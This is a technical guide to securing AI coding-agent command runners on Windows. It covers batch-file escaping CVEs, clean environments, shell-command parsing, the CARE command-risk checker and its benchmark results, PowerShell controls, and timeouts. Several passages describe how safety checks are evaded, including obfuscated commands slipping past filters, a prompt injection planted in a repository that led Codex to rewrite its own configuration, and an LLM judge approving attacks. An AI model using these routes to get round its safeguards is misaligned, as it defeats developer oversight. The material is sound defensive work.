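A batch file is a text file of commands for cmd.exe, with a name ending in `.bat` or `.cmd`. CreateProcess accepts a batch file even though it isn't a program, and starts cmd.exe to run it. Eryk Sun (eryksun) explains in the Python issue *subprocess.Popen on a Windows batch file always acts as if shell=True* that Windows puts the path of cmd.exe and its `/c` option, which means "run this command", in front of the command line. He sees no simple workaround and concludes that running a batch file directly is as risky as setting `shell=True`.

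The risk arises because Python or Node.js quotes the arguments for the C runtime, but cmd.exe then reads them by its own rules. In cmd.exe, a backslash doesn't escape a quotation mark, so a quoted argument may end earlier than it would in the C runtime. cmd.exe would then treat an ampersand later in the same argument as the start of a new command. It also expands environment variables written between percent signs, even inside quotation marks.

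In April 2024, the developers of several programming languages responded to this problem in different ways. Rust's standard library already recognised batch files and escaped their arguments for cmd.exe, but the escaping was incomplete. This flaw is listed as CVE-2024-24576 in the CVE catalogue of publicly known security flaws. Rust's developers improved the escaping and made the library return an error for any argument it can't escape safely.

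Node.js had the same problem, tracked as CVE-2024-27980. Gonzaga (2024), in *Wednesday, April 10, 2024 Security Releases*, rated it high in severity because a malicious argument could run arbitrary commands even with the shell option off. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-27980* attributes the flaw to cmd.exe's complicated parsing rules, which prevented Node.js from escaping arguments safely. The Node.js `spawn` function therefore now fails with the error code EINVAL ("invalid argument") if a developer passes it a batch file without the shell option. Gonzaga announced this as a breaking change because it broke existing programs. The first fix was apparently incomplete. Tenable's *CVE-2024-27980*, which links to a report from July 2024, mentions a further fix for batch files "with all possible extensions".

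Python's developers changed only the documentation. In the discussion of that change, zooba (2024) argued that Windows behaves this way on purpose and that Python, unlike Rust, had never tried to detect batch files. He added that an application is already exploitable if an attacker can influence both the program and its arguments. That is reasonable for most applications but doesn't cover a command runner, where the developer fixes the program and the model supplies only a value. If that program is a batch file, an attacker can exploit the runner through the value alone.

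| Language | A batch file started without the shell option |
|---|---|
| Rust | Runs with arguments escaped for cmd.exe, or fails if safe escaping is impossible |
| Node.js | Fails with an error |
| Python | May run in cmd.exe, with no escaping for cmd.exe |

Python's documentation now warns about this and suggests `shell=True` for a batch file with untrusted arguments, so that Python can escape special characters. This advice seems to conflict with another passage on the same page, which makes the application responsible for all quoting when `shell=True` is on. A command runner can avoid the question by refusing batch files. It should accept only files that end in `.exe`, because the history of the Node.js fix suggests that a list of forbidden extensions is easy to get wrong. With a fixed table of full paths, the developer can make this check once, during setup.

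### Starting npm without its batch file

On Windows, the `npm` command is a batch file, `npm.cmd`. A runner written in Node.js needs a shell to start it, while a runner written in Python can start it without one but shouldn't do so.

npm itself is a JavaScript program. The batch file mainly locates node.exe and npm's main script and then starts one with the other, which the runner can do just as well. With the standard installer, the table entry for `npm test` looks like this:

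```
name         npm_test
program      C:\Program Files\nodejs\node.exe
arguments    C:\Program Files\nodejs\node_modules\npm\bin\npm-cli.js
             test
folder       top folder of the project
fields       none
```

Both files are in a folder that only administrators can change. The batch file looks for a newer copy of npm that the developer may have installed separately, often in the user's profile, and runs that copy if it finds one. The runner's entry skips this search, so the agent may use an older copy of npm than the developer does, but an agent's earlier command can't have replaced that older copy.

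The entry must keep node.exe and the script together, because node.exe is an interpreter and would run any other script that the model named.

This removes the cmd.exe that may otherwise be at the top of the process tree. The one further down remains, because npm still passes the "test" script in package.json to a shell. If the model could add arguments for that script, npm would put them on the line that cmd.exe reads, and their safety would depend on npm's quoting. The allowlist entry therefore has no fields for the model to fill in. A developer who wants the agent to run a single test file could add one field that accepts only the names of existing files in the test folder. The names could contain only letters, digits, dots, hyphens and underscores, and could not start with a hyphen.

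Sometimes the runner can leave out npm too. If package.json defines the tests as `node --test`, which starts the test program built into Node.js, the runner can start node.exe with that option. No shell runs unless the tests start one, and editing package.json no longer changes the command. This skips any steps that npm would run before and after the tests. The agent can still edit the test files, so this does not replace a sandbox.

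### A clean environment

A process's inherited environment variables affect it as much as its arguments do, but they don't appear in the command. PATH determines which `node` a test script finds. Node.js reads extra options from `NODE_OPTIONS`, including one that loads another file before the main script. npm treats any variable whose name starts with `npm_config_` as a setting, and one of these settings chooses the shell for its scripts. A command can therefore pass every check on its program and arguments and still do something the developer never approved. In CVE-2026-22708, a flaw in the code editor Cursor, commands outside the allowlist could change variables that approved commands read later. Giving every command a fresh environment prevents such changes from reaching later commands.

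Both Python and Node.js have an option called `env` that replaces the inherited variables with a set that the runner chooses. The runner should build this set from nothing. Copying its own environment and deleting the dangerous variables would be a denylist, and a developer would have to know every variable that every permitted program reads. For `npm test` on Windows, a reasonable starting set is:

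```
SystemRoot     C:\Windows
ComSpec        C:\Windows\System32\cmd.exe
PATH           C:\Program Files\nodejs;C:\Program Files\Git\cmd;
               C:\Windows\System32
PATHEXT        .COM;.EXE;.BAT;.CMD
TEMP, TMP      C:\agent\temp
USERPROFILE    C:\agent\home
APPDATA        C:\agent\home\AppData\Roaming
LOCALAPPDATA   C:\agent\home\AppData\Local
```

(`PATH` is a single line, split here to fit.) Some Windows programs won't start without `SystemRoot`, according to Python's documentation. `ComSpec` names the command shell, so the runner sets it to the real cmd.exe instead of copying the inherited value. `PATHEXT` lists the extensions that cmd.exe tries when a command has none. It includes `.CMD` because many JavaScript tools install as batch files, which npm's shell has to find. The last four lines send temporary files, caches and personal settings to folders set aside for the agent.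 On Linux, `PATH`, `HOME`, `LANG` (the language) and `TMPDIR` are often enough.

If a test fails because a variable is missing, the developer adds that one variable. If a test needs a password, the developer should supply one that works only on a test system, and supply it only to that command.

On Windows, Node.js can use the wrong `PATH` in two cases. Environment variable names are case-insensitive there, so if the set given to a new program contains both `PATH` and `Path`, Node.js passes on only the one that sorts first. Capitals sort before lowercase letters, so a runner that copies an inherited `PATH` and adds its own safe `Path` would pass on the inherited one. If the set has no `PATH` at all, Node.js searches for the program in the runner's own `PATH`. Using a full path to the program avoids that search, and starting from an empty set of variables avoids the duplicate.

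A clean environment can't control settings that programs read from files. For example, npm reads a settings file in the project folder, and the agent may be able to edit that file. Moving the home folder to `C:\agent\home` keeps tools from finding the developer's login keys in the usual place, but any program can still open them by their full path.

### When the command has to be shell text

Some harnesses take commands only as lines of shell text, which models write fluently, often with several programs joined by pipes.

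A runner can accept a line of text without passing it to a shell. Python's `shlex.split` divides a line into arguments the way a Unix shell does. It turns `cat notes;date` into `cat` and `notes;date`, which the runner can check against its allowlist and start directly. This is sound because the runner starts exactly the list it has checked. If the line was meant as two commands, though, the model will get a confusing error about a missing file. A better runner rejects any metacharacter outside quotation marks and tells the model to send one command at a time. `shlex.split` also removes single backslashes, which breaks Windows paths unless the model quotes them.

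When the runner does hand the line to a shell, a filter that searches for forbidden words checks the line as the model wrote it. Bash then changes the line before executing it, removing quotation marks, replacing variables with their values and running any nested commands to insert their output. The same command can therefore be written in endless ways, and the filter has to recognise all of them. *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI, found that ten of eleven popular open-source agents could let a dangerous command reach the shell, some through a faulty filter and others because they had none or let users switch off the sandbox.

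The runner should convert the line to a normal form before deciding whether to allow it. A parser, a program that analyses text by the grammar of a language, breaks the line into its separate commands, arguments and output files. The runner strips quotation marks, extracts nested commands and reduces different spellings to the same one. It can then determine which programs would run and which files they would touch. The runner should refuse the line if the parser can't parse it, or if part of it depends on a value that won't be known until bash runs it.

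### How much a parser-based check catches

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built and tested such a check for bash commands. It first rewrites each command into a normal form without running any part of it. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1: for the kind of program, the files involved, any match with 139 known dangerous patterns, and the structure of the line. The file score distinguishes reading from writing. Reading an ordinary file in a system folder scores 0.10, while writing one there scores 0.70. The total is a weighted sum:

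```
total = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure
```

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. Commands in between go to a language model for a decision, unless the evidence is already strong enough to block them. In one example from Liu and colleagues, an agent copies a finished build to another computer with rsync, a file-copying program. The program scores 0.40 because it uses the network, and a pattern for copying between computers scores 0.75. The total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just under the limit for blocking, so the command went to the language model, which correctly judged it safe.

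The main test used 549 commands. The 220 dangerous ones came mostly from public collections of attack examples, and the 329 safe ones mostly from NL2Bash, a collection of everyday commands with descriptions in English. Liu and colleagues tuned the weights and limits on other commands. The results for CARE and some of its rivals were:

| Check | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | Average time |
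|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.27% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer, four layers of rules | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |
| Language model judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without a language model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

Liu and colleagues count twelve baselines, but these include both versions of CARE and a check that allows everything, which leaves nine real competing methods. Some of these were at a disadvantage. OpenClaw4Layer is Liu and colleagues' reconstruction of another team's published design, and Granite Guardian was not made for shell commands.

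CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands. The language model didn't change that number, and it kept three safe commands from being wrongly flagged, too few to be statistically significant. Only 23 commands reached the model, but they made the slowest 1% of checks much slower, at about 50 milliseconds or more. That delay is still negligible next to the minutes an agent may spend on a task. CARE also hardly interfered with ordinary work. In a test of 300 harmless tasks with up to five turns each, an agent solved 65.33% both with CARE and with no check at all.

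CARE did worse on three other collections of dangerous commands, each paired with safe ones, wrongly blocking between 8.13% and 13.04% of the safe commands. The test was deliberately hard, since about a third of the commands in the pool that supplied the safe ones contained dangerous-looking words, but real projects also contain many such commands.

Liu and colleagues did not test CARE with the conversion to normal form switched off, so the value of that step is hard to isolate. On 250 commands they had disguised, the text patterns caught 39.2% and CARE without its language model caught 91.6%. This is consistent with the conversion helping, but CARE also has many more rules. Removing the score for structure lowered detection on the main test by less than three percentage points, whereas removing the score for the kind of program lowered it to 42.27%. Parsing seems to matter mainly because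 it lets the other checks examine the right program and files.

In another experiment, a language model wrote 600 attack commands, and Liu and colleagues ran those that passed each check in an isolated container. With no check, 74.83% succeeded. CARE reduced this to 37.33% without its language model but only to 52.50% with it, because the model approved commands that the rules had flagged. The same model had written the attacks, which may be why it approved them. For a cautious developer, leaving the model out is the better choice, despite a few more false alarms.

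Liu and colleagues also calculate how CARE would perform if one command in a hundred were dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, it would stop about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 safe ones. More than half of its refusals would be mistakes, so a person who has to review them may soon stop reading carefully.

CARE's weights let unknown programs through by default, as a denylist would. A program that CARE doesn't know gets 0.35 for its kind, which adds only 0.105 to the total. That is below the limit of 0.15, so the command passes if there is no other evidence against it. Lowering the limit to 0.10 would catch these commands, and in the test it raised detection to 96.82%, but it also blocked 23.10% of the safe commands. A developer with an allowlist can instead refuse any line in which the parser finds a program that isn't on the list.

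CARE checks each command separately, so it can miss an attack that downloads a file in one command and runs it in another. It also covers only bash and similar shells on Linux. A runner on the Windows laptop would need one parser for cmd.exe and another for PowerShell.

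## Deciding whether PowerShell and other interpreters may run

Before writing a parser for PowerShell, a developer has to decide whether the agent may use PowerShell at all. PowerShell is Microsoft's shell and scripting language for administering Windows, and a single allowlist entry for it lets the agent do almost anything the developer's account can do.

### What one entry for PowerShell permits

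Unlike git, PowerShell takes code as its input. If the allowlist entry doesn't restrict its arguments, the model can write any code, and PowerShell will run it under the developer's account.

Much of that code never starts a second program. PowerShell's built-in commands, which Microsoft calls cmdlets, do their work from inside the PowerShell process. Blocking the separate program for a task therefore doesn't block the cmdlet that does the same thing:

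| Task | Separate Windows program | PowerShell command |
|---|---|---|
| Download a file | `curl.exe` | `Invoke-WebRequest` |
| End a process | `taskkill.exe` | `Stop-Process` |
| Change the registry, where Windows keeps its settings | `reg.exe` | `Set-ItemProperty` |
| Schedule a program to run later | `schtasks.exe` | `Register-ScheduledTask` |

Removing the dangerous cmdlets would not be enough, because PowerShell code can also delete files, open network connections and start programs through .NET, Microsoft's general programming library.

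PowerShell can also use Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), an interface for reading and changing the settings of a Windows computer. A program started through WMI is the child of a Windows service instead of PowerShell, so it is outside the command's process tree and keeps running when the runner ends that tree. Giving the agent its own Windows account helps, because the runner can then search for leftover processes by account.

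### The same argument applies to other interpreters

None of this is peculiar to PowerShell. Other interpreters that an agent might use on Windows have similar abilities:

| Interpreter | Comes with Windows | Can delete files itself | Can open network connections itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| cmd.exe | Yes | Yes | No |
| bash | No | No, but it can overwrite them | In most builds |
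| Python | No | Yes | Yes |
| Node.js | No | Yes | Yes |

The gaps in the table matter little because all five can start other programs. For example, cmd.exe can't download a file itself, but it can start `curl.exe`, which comes with Windows.

An allowlist that excludes PowerShell but allows Python with any arguments therefore adds very little protection. Such lists are easy to write by accident. The command checker in noxrunner, a library for running commands in a sandbox, has an allowlist described in its comments as permitting reading and writing but "no deletion". The list includes Python, Node.js, bash and two other shells, any of which can delete files or start a program that does, so only the sandbox around the commands can limit the damage.

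Users make the same mistake when they write their own rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users of Codex, its coding agent, allowed every command beginning with `python`. Such a rule approves any code the model can write in Python, though it looks narrower than full access because it names one program.

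Excluding PowerShell makes a difference when every other entry on the list is narrow. An agent that has only the read-only git rule and the search wrapper can't run code of its own, but adding PowerShell would let it. On the laptop in the example, the agent can also run `npm test`, and a test it has edited can start PowerShell. A developer who wants to exclude PowerShell there has to exclude `npm test` as well, or run the tests in a sandbox.

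### An interpreter with a fixed script

An interpreter is much less dangerous if the developer, not the model, chooses the code it runs. The runner always starts the interpreter with a fixed script, which a person has reviewed and the agent can't change. The model supplies at most a few checked values.

Suppose the agent needs to find out which process still occupies the test server's network port. PowerShell can answer this with a short script:

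```
param([ValidateRange(1024, 65535)] [int] $Port)
$env:PSModulePath = "$PSHOME\Modules"
Get-NetTCPConnection -LocalPort $Port -State Listen |
    Select-Object LocalAddress, OwningProcess
```

The allowlist entry fixes everything except the port number:

```
name         port_owner
program      C:\Windows\System32\WindowsPowerShell\v1.0\powershell.exe
arguments    -NoProfile  -NonInteractive
             -File  C:\Program Files\runner\port-owner.ps1
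             -Port  PORT
fields       port: whole number from 1024 to 65535
```

The `-File` option makes PowerShell run the named script and pass it the port as a parameter. With `-Command`, PowerShell would treat the rest of the line as code, so a badly checked value could be executed. `-NoProfile` skips the profile, a script that PowerShell normally runs at startup. The profile is usually in the developer's Documents folder, where an earlier command could have changed it.

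The second line of the script closes a similar gap by limiting PowerShell's search for modules to those installed with it, in a folder that only administrators can change. Modules are packages of code that supply many of PowerShell's commands. PowerShell normally also searches a folder in the user's profile, where a planted module could supply a false `Get-NetTCPConnection`.

The script has to be in a protected folder too. If it were in the project, the agent could edit it and run its own code under the old approval. If a script has to stay in the project, the runner can check its hash before each run, along with the hash of every other project file the script loads.

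Python and Node.js need the same care. Python's `-I` option, for example, makes it ignore its own environment variables and the user's package folder. In any language, the reviewer must check that the script never runs its input as code, because a fixed script that does so lets the agent run arbitrary code, just as the interpreter would.

The main drawback is that somebody has to write and review a script for each new job. This is manageable for a dozen routine tasks, and the log from the trial period shows which tasks those are. This approach doesn't work when the agent's job is to write new code and run it.

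### Microsoft's controls on PowerShell

Windows has four features that might seem to make a general allowlist entry for PowerShell safe. They serve different purposes, and Microsoft claims less protection from some of them than their names suggest.

#### Execution policy

The execution policy determines when PowerShell loads configuration files and runs script files. An administrator can set it for a computer, a user or a single session. Microsoft states that the policy "isn't a security system that restricts user actions", because a user who can't run a script can type its contents at the command line. An agent normally does the same, since its harness passes the model's code to PowerShell as text.

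A startup option can also set a different policy for one run. Holmes (2008), then a developer on Microsoft's PowerShell team, argued that this is not a security bug, because code that can start PowerShell with that option already controls the machine. An administrator can override the option through Group Policy, Windows's system for central settings, but code that the model passes as text still runs.

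The policy can block a harmless command while allowing a destructive one. In PowerShell, `npm` may refer to a script, `npm.ps1`, and OpenAI warns Codex users that Windows may refuse to run it. The agent on the laptop could then fail to run the project's tests but still delete the project with a cmdlet. OpenAI suggests the `RemoteSigned` policy, which permits local scripts but requires a signature on downloaded ones. The `port_owner` script also needs a setting like this, because the default policy on a Windows laptop blocks all script files.

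#### Constrained Language Mode

Constrained Language Mode lets PowerShell code run cmdlets and ordinary programs but limits it to a short list of .NET types, so the code can't call most of .NET or reach Windows functions through it. In an example from Microsoft, a function takes a port number as a custom type. PowerShell normally converts the number 22 to that type automatically, but in constrained mode the conversion fails. Microsoft also disables the command for attaching to another PowerShell session on the same computer, because code could use it to run in a session with fewer restrictions.

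The mode depends on App Control, the Windows allowlist for the whole computer, and PowerShell switches to it automatically when an App Control policy is active. Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language mode and the Dot-Source Operator* explains that script files the policy trusts, for example by signature or hash, still run with the full language, while typed code is always constrained. This suits an agent with fixed scripts quite well, because the reviewed scripts keep the full language and any code the model improvises is constrained.

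Some administrators have instead turned the mode on with an environment variable that Microsoft created for its own testing. Microsoft calls this unwise because an attacker can easily change the variable. Building a fresh environment for each command doesn't solve the problem, because the command could remove the variable and start a second PowerShell without it. The remedy is an App Control policy, which the variable can't override.

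Even with such a policy, `Remove-Item` deletes files in constrained mode. The mode mainly stops code from using .NET to get around the list of approved programs. It doesn't separate the agent's files from the developer's.

Constrained Language mode also breaks some legitimate software. Citrix's *PowerShell Constrained Language mode* (2026) warns customers that uberAgent, a monitoring product, collects various measurements through PowerShell, and that most of the interfaces it uses need the full language. An administrator has to find and approve scripts that need the full language before enforcing a policy.

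Python has no comparable mode for Windows to turn on under an App Control policy. If an administrator has already set up such a policy, replacing PowerShell with unrestricted Python could weaken the computer's protection.

#### Just Enough Administration

Just Enough Administration (JEA) comes closest to the kind of allowlist a command runner needs. An administrator sets up a PowerShell connection and lists the commands available through it, along with the parameters and values each one accepts. A person or agent using the connection might be able to restart one named service but no others. In its usual configuration, JEA also prevents the user from writing scripts in the session.

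Microsoft presents Just Enough Administration (JEA) as a way to delegate administrative work without making everyone an administrator. The commands often run under a temporary account, which has administrator rights by default on most machines. A mistake in the list of allowed commands can therefore give an agent more power than the developer has. Microsoft warns against allowing commands that can run arbitrary code, such as those that start processes or create services.

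This is a strong option for an agent that looks after servers. It helps much less on the laptop, because even if the administrator added npm to the list, `npm test` would still run the project's code, possibly now with administrator rights.

#### Script logging

Script block logging writes the code that PowerShell processes to the Windows event log. If a command builds more code while it runs, PowerShell logs that code too, so an investigator can see what a disguised command did. A separate feature, transcription, saves the commands and their output as text.

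Neither feature stops a command, and neither can record what happens inside Node.js. A test that deletes files would appear in PowerShell's log only as `npm test`. Both features can copy passwords into the logs if the code contains them, so an administrator should restrict who can read the logs and may want to encrypt them.

### How Codex analyses PowerShell

Codex allows PowerShell and tries to work out what each command will do. Its developers adopted PowerShell because the model often wrote bash commands on Windows, and these usually failed unless the user had installed a Linux environment (eddy-win and Escardo, 2025, *Bridge command generation to powershell when on Windows*). Codex began to send commands to PowerShell where it was available and to tell the model which shell it was using.

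Every command then begins with `powershell.exe`, so a rule that checks only the program's name can't tell one from another. Codex has to look inside the text. It does this with a syntax tree, a representation of code that shows its commands and how they fit together. For a line that lists the project's files and searches them for the word "cart", a simplified tree would look like this:

```
pipeline
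├── command   Get-ChildItem   argument  -Recurse
└── command   Select-String   argument  cart
```

Codex can check both commands without running either of them. If it recognises both as safe, the line needs no approval.

An earlier version used a parser that OpenAI's developers had written. It didn't recognise one way PowerShell nests a command inside an argument and treated the nested command as an ordinary word, so a harmless listing command could contain a second program that Codex never checked. The remedy was to have PowerShell parse the text and return the tree, as Bolin (2025) describes in *fix*, the notes to the code change. Codex already used a parsing library for bash, but Bolin had found none of similar quality for PowerShell.

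Starting a new PowerShell process for every check was slow, especially in Codex's own tests. In *shell-command*, Bolin (2026, under the username bolinfest) introduced the current design, which keeps a parser process open and reuses it. The parser process rejects any construct it doesn't support. Each request has an identifier, so if the process dies or its answers get out of order, Codex treats the check as failed. The older `powershell.exe` and the newer `pwsh.exe` accept slightly different languages, so each has its own parser process.

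For several months, this analysis didn't extend to the rules that users write. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that a rule matches the beginning of a command's argument list and can allow the command to run outside the sandbox, ask the user or forbid it. When bash, zsh or sh receives a simple chain of commands, Codex splits the chain, checks each part and applies the strictest result. The page doesn't mention PowerShell.

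Before a change in May 2026, Codex on Windows compared users' rules with the outer `powershell.exe` command (iceweasel-oai, 2026, *execpolicy*). A rule about `git push` never matched, because the first word was always `powershell.exe`. An automated test for this kind of rule existed but didn't run on Windows. Codex now compares the rules with the commands inside the text passed to PowerShell, and the test runs on Windows too.

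Codex still interpreted some commands differently from PowerShell after it adopted PowerShell's own parser. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), a record that OpenAI supplied, concerns a token that makes PowerShell stop interpreting the rest of a line in the usual way. Codex interpreted the token differently and classed some unsafe commands as safe. Since Codex was already using PowerShell's parser, the error probably arose when Codex converted the parser's tree into a list of words.

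An attacker could have exploited the error by planting instructions in a repository. If Codex followed them, it could run a git command that wrote a file, such as Codex's own configuration, without asking the user. When Codex next loaded that configuration, it could start the attacker's program with the user's privileges. The flaw didn't turn off the file sandbox, which could still block the write if the configuration was outside the permitted folders. Researchers at Compass Security found the flaw, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.131.0 by treating the token as unsupported, so Codex no longer approves such commands automatically.

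Daniel Vaughan's *The Windows Sandbox Deep Dive*, an independent guide, reports two more changes. Since version 0.142.2, Codex has asked for approval whenever a PowerShell command contains executable code that the checker can't inspect, such as code the command builds while running. Codex also no longer runs the safety check on macOS and Linux, where a repository could supply a fake `pwsh` program that the check would start before any sandbox applied. A developer who builds a similar checker should start the parser from a fixed path, like any other program.

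These faults are a reason for such checkers to accept only the constructs they can fully analyze. Even then, a syntax tree shows only which commands the text contains. The tree for `npm test` is very simple, but it shows nothing about the code in the tests.

### The case for allowing PowerShell

Windows administrators depend on PowerShell to manage services, user accounts and event logs across many machines, and it has no convenient substitute for such work. TechTarget considers disabling it "generally not feasible for most organizations", even though attackers use it often. An agent that does this work without PowerShell would need many separate tools.

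Coding agents also depend on PowerShell. Docker's command tool gives the model information about differences in PowerShell's syntax, and Codex still relies on PowerShell on Windows. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix in version 0.169.0 for PowerShell sessions in the Windows sandbox. Removing PowerShell from the allowlist would disable nearly every command in such a product, and the developer would have to replace its command tool with one that starts programs directly.

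A strict rule can also make users less careful. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen recalls that Codex users on Windows once had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give the agent full access. Having to approve hundreds of harmless commands gives users a strong reason to choose full access.

These arguments justify allowing PowerShell, but running it with the developer's full permissions is still unsafe. They are strongest where an operating-system sandbox limits what all the agent's commands can access. OpenAI's *Windows* describes a sandbox that blocks writes outside the working folder and requires approval for network access. In such a sandbox, banning PowerShell while allowing `npm test` would make the agent's work harder without adding much protection.

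Excluding PowerShell is the better default for a coding agent that runs without a sandbox. Coding agents mostly use PowerShell to list, read and search files, and the harness can provide separate tools for those jobs. An agent that administers Windows can use fixed scripts or Just Enough Administration (JEA) for its routine work, with a person approving anything else.

### Choosing a rule

The same decision applies to PowerShell, cmd.exe, bash, Python and Node.js. A runner can treat commands differently. On the laptop, it could run the `port_owner` script with the developer's normal permissions but allow `npm test` only in a sandbox.

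| Decision | When it fits | What the runner must enforce | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the interpreter | The harness has its own tools for files and searches, and no sandbox is available | Exclude every interpreter that accepts free code, along with `npm test` and other commands that run project code | An approved program may have an option or setting that starts an interpreter |
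| Permit fixed scripts | The agent needs a limited set of known jobs | Use full paths, protect the scripts and everything they load, fix the options and check each value | A reviewed script may contain a mistake or run its input as code |
| Permit freely inside an operating-system sandbox | The agent has to run tests, builds or code it has written | Refuse the command if the sandbox doesn't start, and keep passwords out of the environment | The code can still damage or leak anything the sandbox lets it reach, including the project itself |

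## Setting a timeout that holds

A permitted command can run forever, even in a good sandbox. For example, the agent on the laptop might edit a loop in the project's code so that it never ends, then run `npm test`. The harness can't give the model a result until the command runner stops waiting, so the task stalls.

### Three ways to measure time

A runner can set three kinds of time limit on a command. A wall-clock timeout limits the total elapsed time. An idle-output limit ends a command that has printed nothing for a set period. A processor-time limit counts only the time the processor spends executing the program.

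An endless loop keeps a processor core busy, so a processor-time limit of 60 seconds stops it after about a minute. A program waiting for a password uses almost no processor time and could wait for a week without reaching that limit, but an idle-output limit stops it soon after the prompt appears. A download also uses very little processor time once the server stops sending data. An idle-output limit won't stop it if its progress line keeps redrawing, because each redraw counts as output.

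| Command | Wall-clock limit | Idle-output limit | Processor-time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless loop that prints nothing | Ends it | Ends it | Ends it |
| Endless loop that keeps printing | Ends it | Misses it | Ends it |
| Program waiting for a password | Ends it | Ends it | Misses it |
| Stalled download that prints nothing | Ends it | Ends it | Misses it |
| Stalled download that redraws its progress | Ends it | Misses it | Misses it |

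Every runner therefore needs a wall-clock timeout. The other limits can end some stuck commands sooner, but they also end healthy ones. A compiler may work for minutes without printing anything, and many programs buffer their output when they write to a pipe instead of a screen. Processor time adds up across cores, so a build that keeps eight cores busy for 15 seconds uses 120 seconds of processor time.

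### Who sets the deadline

Many command tools let the model request a time limit, and Docker's accepts one with each call. This is useful because the model can often predict that a full build will take longer than a file listing. But a model that is mistaken or following planted instructions could request a whole day, so the runner needs to enforce a maximum.

*src / execution / processRunner.ts* is a command runner for LM Studio, an application for running language models on one's own computer. It limits timeouts to a configured maximum, which also applies when the model doesn't request a timeout.

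Taking the smaller of the requested value and the maximum doesn't always limit the timeout, because zero often has a special meaning. In LM Studio's runner, a timeout of zero starts no timer. If a runner that follows this convention compares a requested 0 with a maximum of 600, it picks 0 and the command can run forever. A safer runner accepts only whole numbers from 1 to the maximum.

According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.211 could read a timeout written as `1e6`, meaning one million, as 1. A project's settings file can also set such variables for everyone working on the project, according to the same page, although organisation-managed settings take precedence. A runner's developer should keep the maximum timeout in a file that neither the project nor the agent can change.

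### From launch to partial result

The following Python sketch runs a command with a limit of `limit` seconds, a grace period of 5 seconds and 2 seconds to collect the remaining output:

```
process  = Popen(args, stdin=DEVNULL, stdout=PIPE, stderr=STDOUT)
deadline = monotonic() + limit
reader   = start_reader(process.stdout, cap=1_000_000)

timed_out = not wait_until(process, deadline)
if timed_out:
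    request_stop(process)
    wait_until(process, monotonic() + 5)

end_tree(process)
drain_end = monotonic() + 2
wait_until(process, drain_end)
reader.join(timeout=max(0, drain_end - monotonic()))
return reader.output_so_far(), process.returncode, timed_out
```

The developer has to write the reader and three functions. `wait_until` waits until a given moment for the process to end and reports whether it did. `request_stop` sends the program a request to finish. `end_tree` forcibly ends the process and all its descendants, and it works differently on each operating system.

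Setting standard input to `DEVNULL` gives the program an empty input. A program that tries to read from it reaches the end immediately and usually fails with an error, which is much better than hanging silently for two minutes. Without this setting, the program inherits the runner's input and may wait for it or consume data meant for the harness. An empty input doesn't help with programs that read passwords from the terminal, as sudo does. LM Studio's runner also sets the environment variable `CI` to 1. Many development tools treat this as a sign that they are running on an automated build server, and some then stop prompting for input or watching for file changes.

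The runner measures the timeout with a monotonic clock, which only moves forward. The ordinary system clock can jump when the computer corrects its time, which could end a command early or give it an extra hour. The runner calculates the deadline once so that repeated waits can't extend it. Operating systems differ in whether a monotonic clock keeps running while a laptop sleeps. If it does, and the developer closes the lid during a test, the command may time out as soon as the laptop wakes.

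The reader has to collect output while the command runs so that the pipe never fills up. It should take whatever text is available on each read and store it up to the cap. It must then keep reading and discard the rest. If it stopped at the cap, a healthy command could stall and time out.

The output cap has to apply while the tool is reading the output. Python's `communicate` function keeps everything it reads in memory, and its documentation warns against using it for large or unlimited output. ToolRegistry Hub's *Bash Tool*, a command tool written in Python, cuts output to 64 KB only after Python has collected all of it. The model then gets a short result, but a program that prints endlessly can fill the computer's memory before the timeout.

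When a command's output is too long to give the model in full, keeping both the beginning and the end seems better than keeping only the beginning, because compilers and test programs often print their summary last. LM Studio's runner saves up to 20 MB of output by default and gives the model a preview, with about 60% taken from the beginning and 40% from the end. *exec*, the documentation for the PicoClaw agent's command tool, describes keeping only the first 10,000 characters.

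On Linux and macOS, the runner requests that a program stop by sending a signal called SIGTERM, so the program can save its work and delete its temporary files. PicoClaw then waits 2 seconds before ending the program by force.

Windows has no direct equivalent of SIGTERM. Python's `terminate` function sends that signal on Linux and macOS, but on Windows it ends the program by force, as `kill` does. A developer who calls `terminate`, waits five seconds and then calls `kill` therefore gives the program no time to clean up on Windows. For console programs, eryksun suggests starting the command in a new process group and sending it a Ctrl+Break event, as if someone had pressed those keys, which the program can handle by cleaning up. If the program has no console or ignores the event, the runner has to end it by force.

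**Exit status and result.** After `end_tree`, the runner collects the exit code and whatever output the reader has stored. It reports the timeout separately, since a program that stops politely during the grace period may well return zero. LM Studio's runner records a timeout, a cancellation by the user and an ordinary failure as different outcomes. For the endless test, the model might receive:

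```
outcome      timed out after 120 s, then ended by force
exit code    1 (set when the process was ended)
output       first 6,000 and last 4,000 of 48,210 characters
warning      files may be incomplete; check before running again
```

ToolRegistry Hub returns a separate flag for timeouts too, but loses the partial output on Linux. When `run` times out there, Python supplies the captured output as raw bytes, even if the developer asked for text. The tool keeps only text, so it returns an empty string and the model can't see which test was running when time ran out.

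### When a descendant holds the output open

A common bug keeps a runner waiting long after it has killed the command. A process usually passes its standard output to any process it starts, so npm, cmd.exe, the test program and the test server can all hold the same pipe open. A runner that reads to the end of the output has to wait until all of them have closed the pipe, even if it has already killed npm.

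If the runner kills npm after 120 seconds and then reads the remaining output, the server still holds the pipe open. Nothing makes the server print anything or exit, so the runner waits for as long as the server runs.

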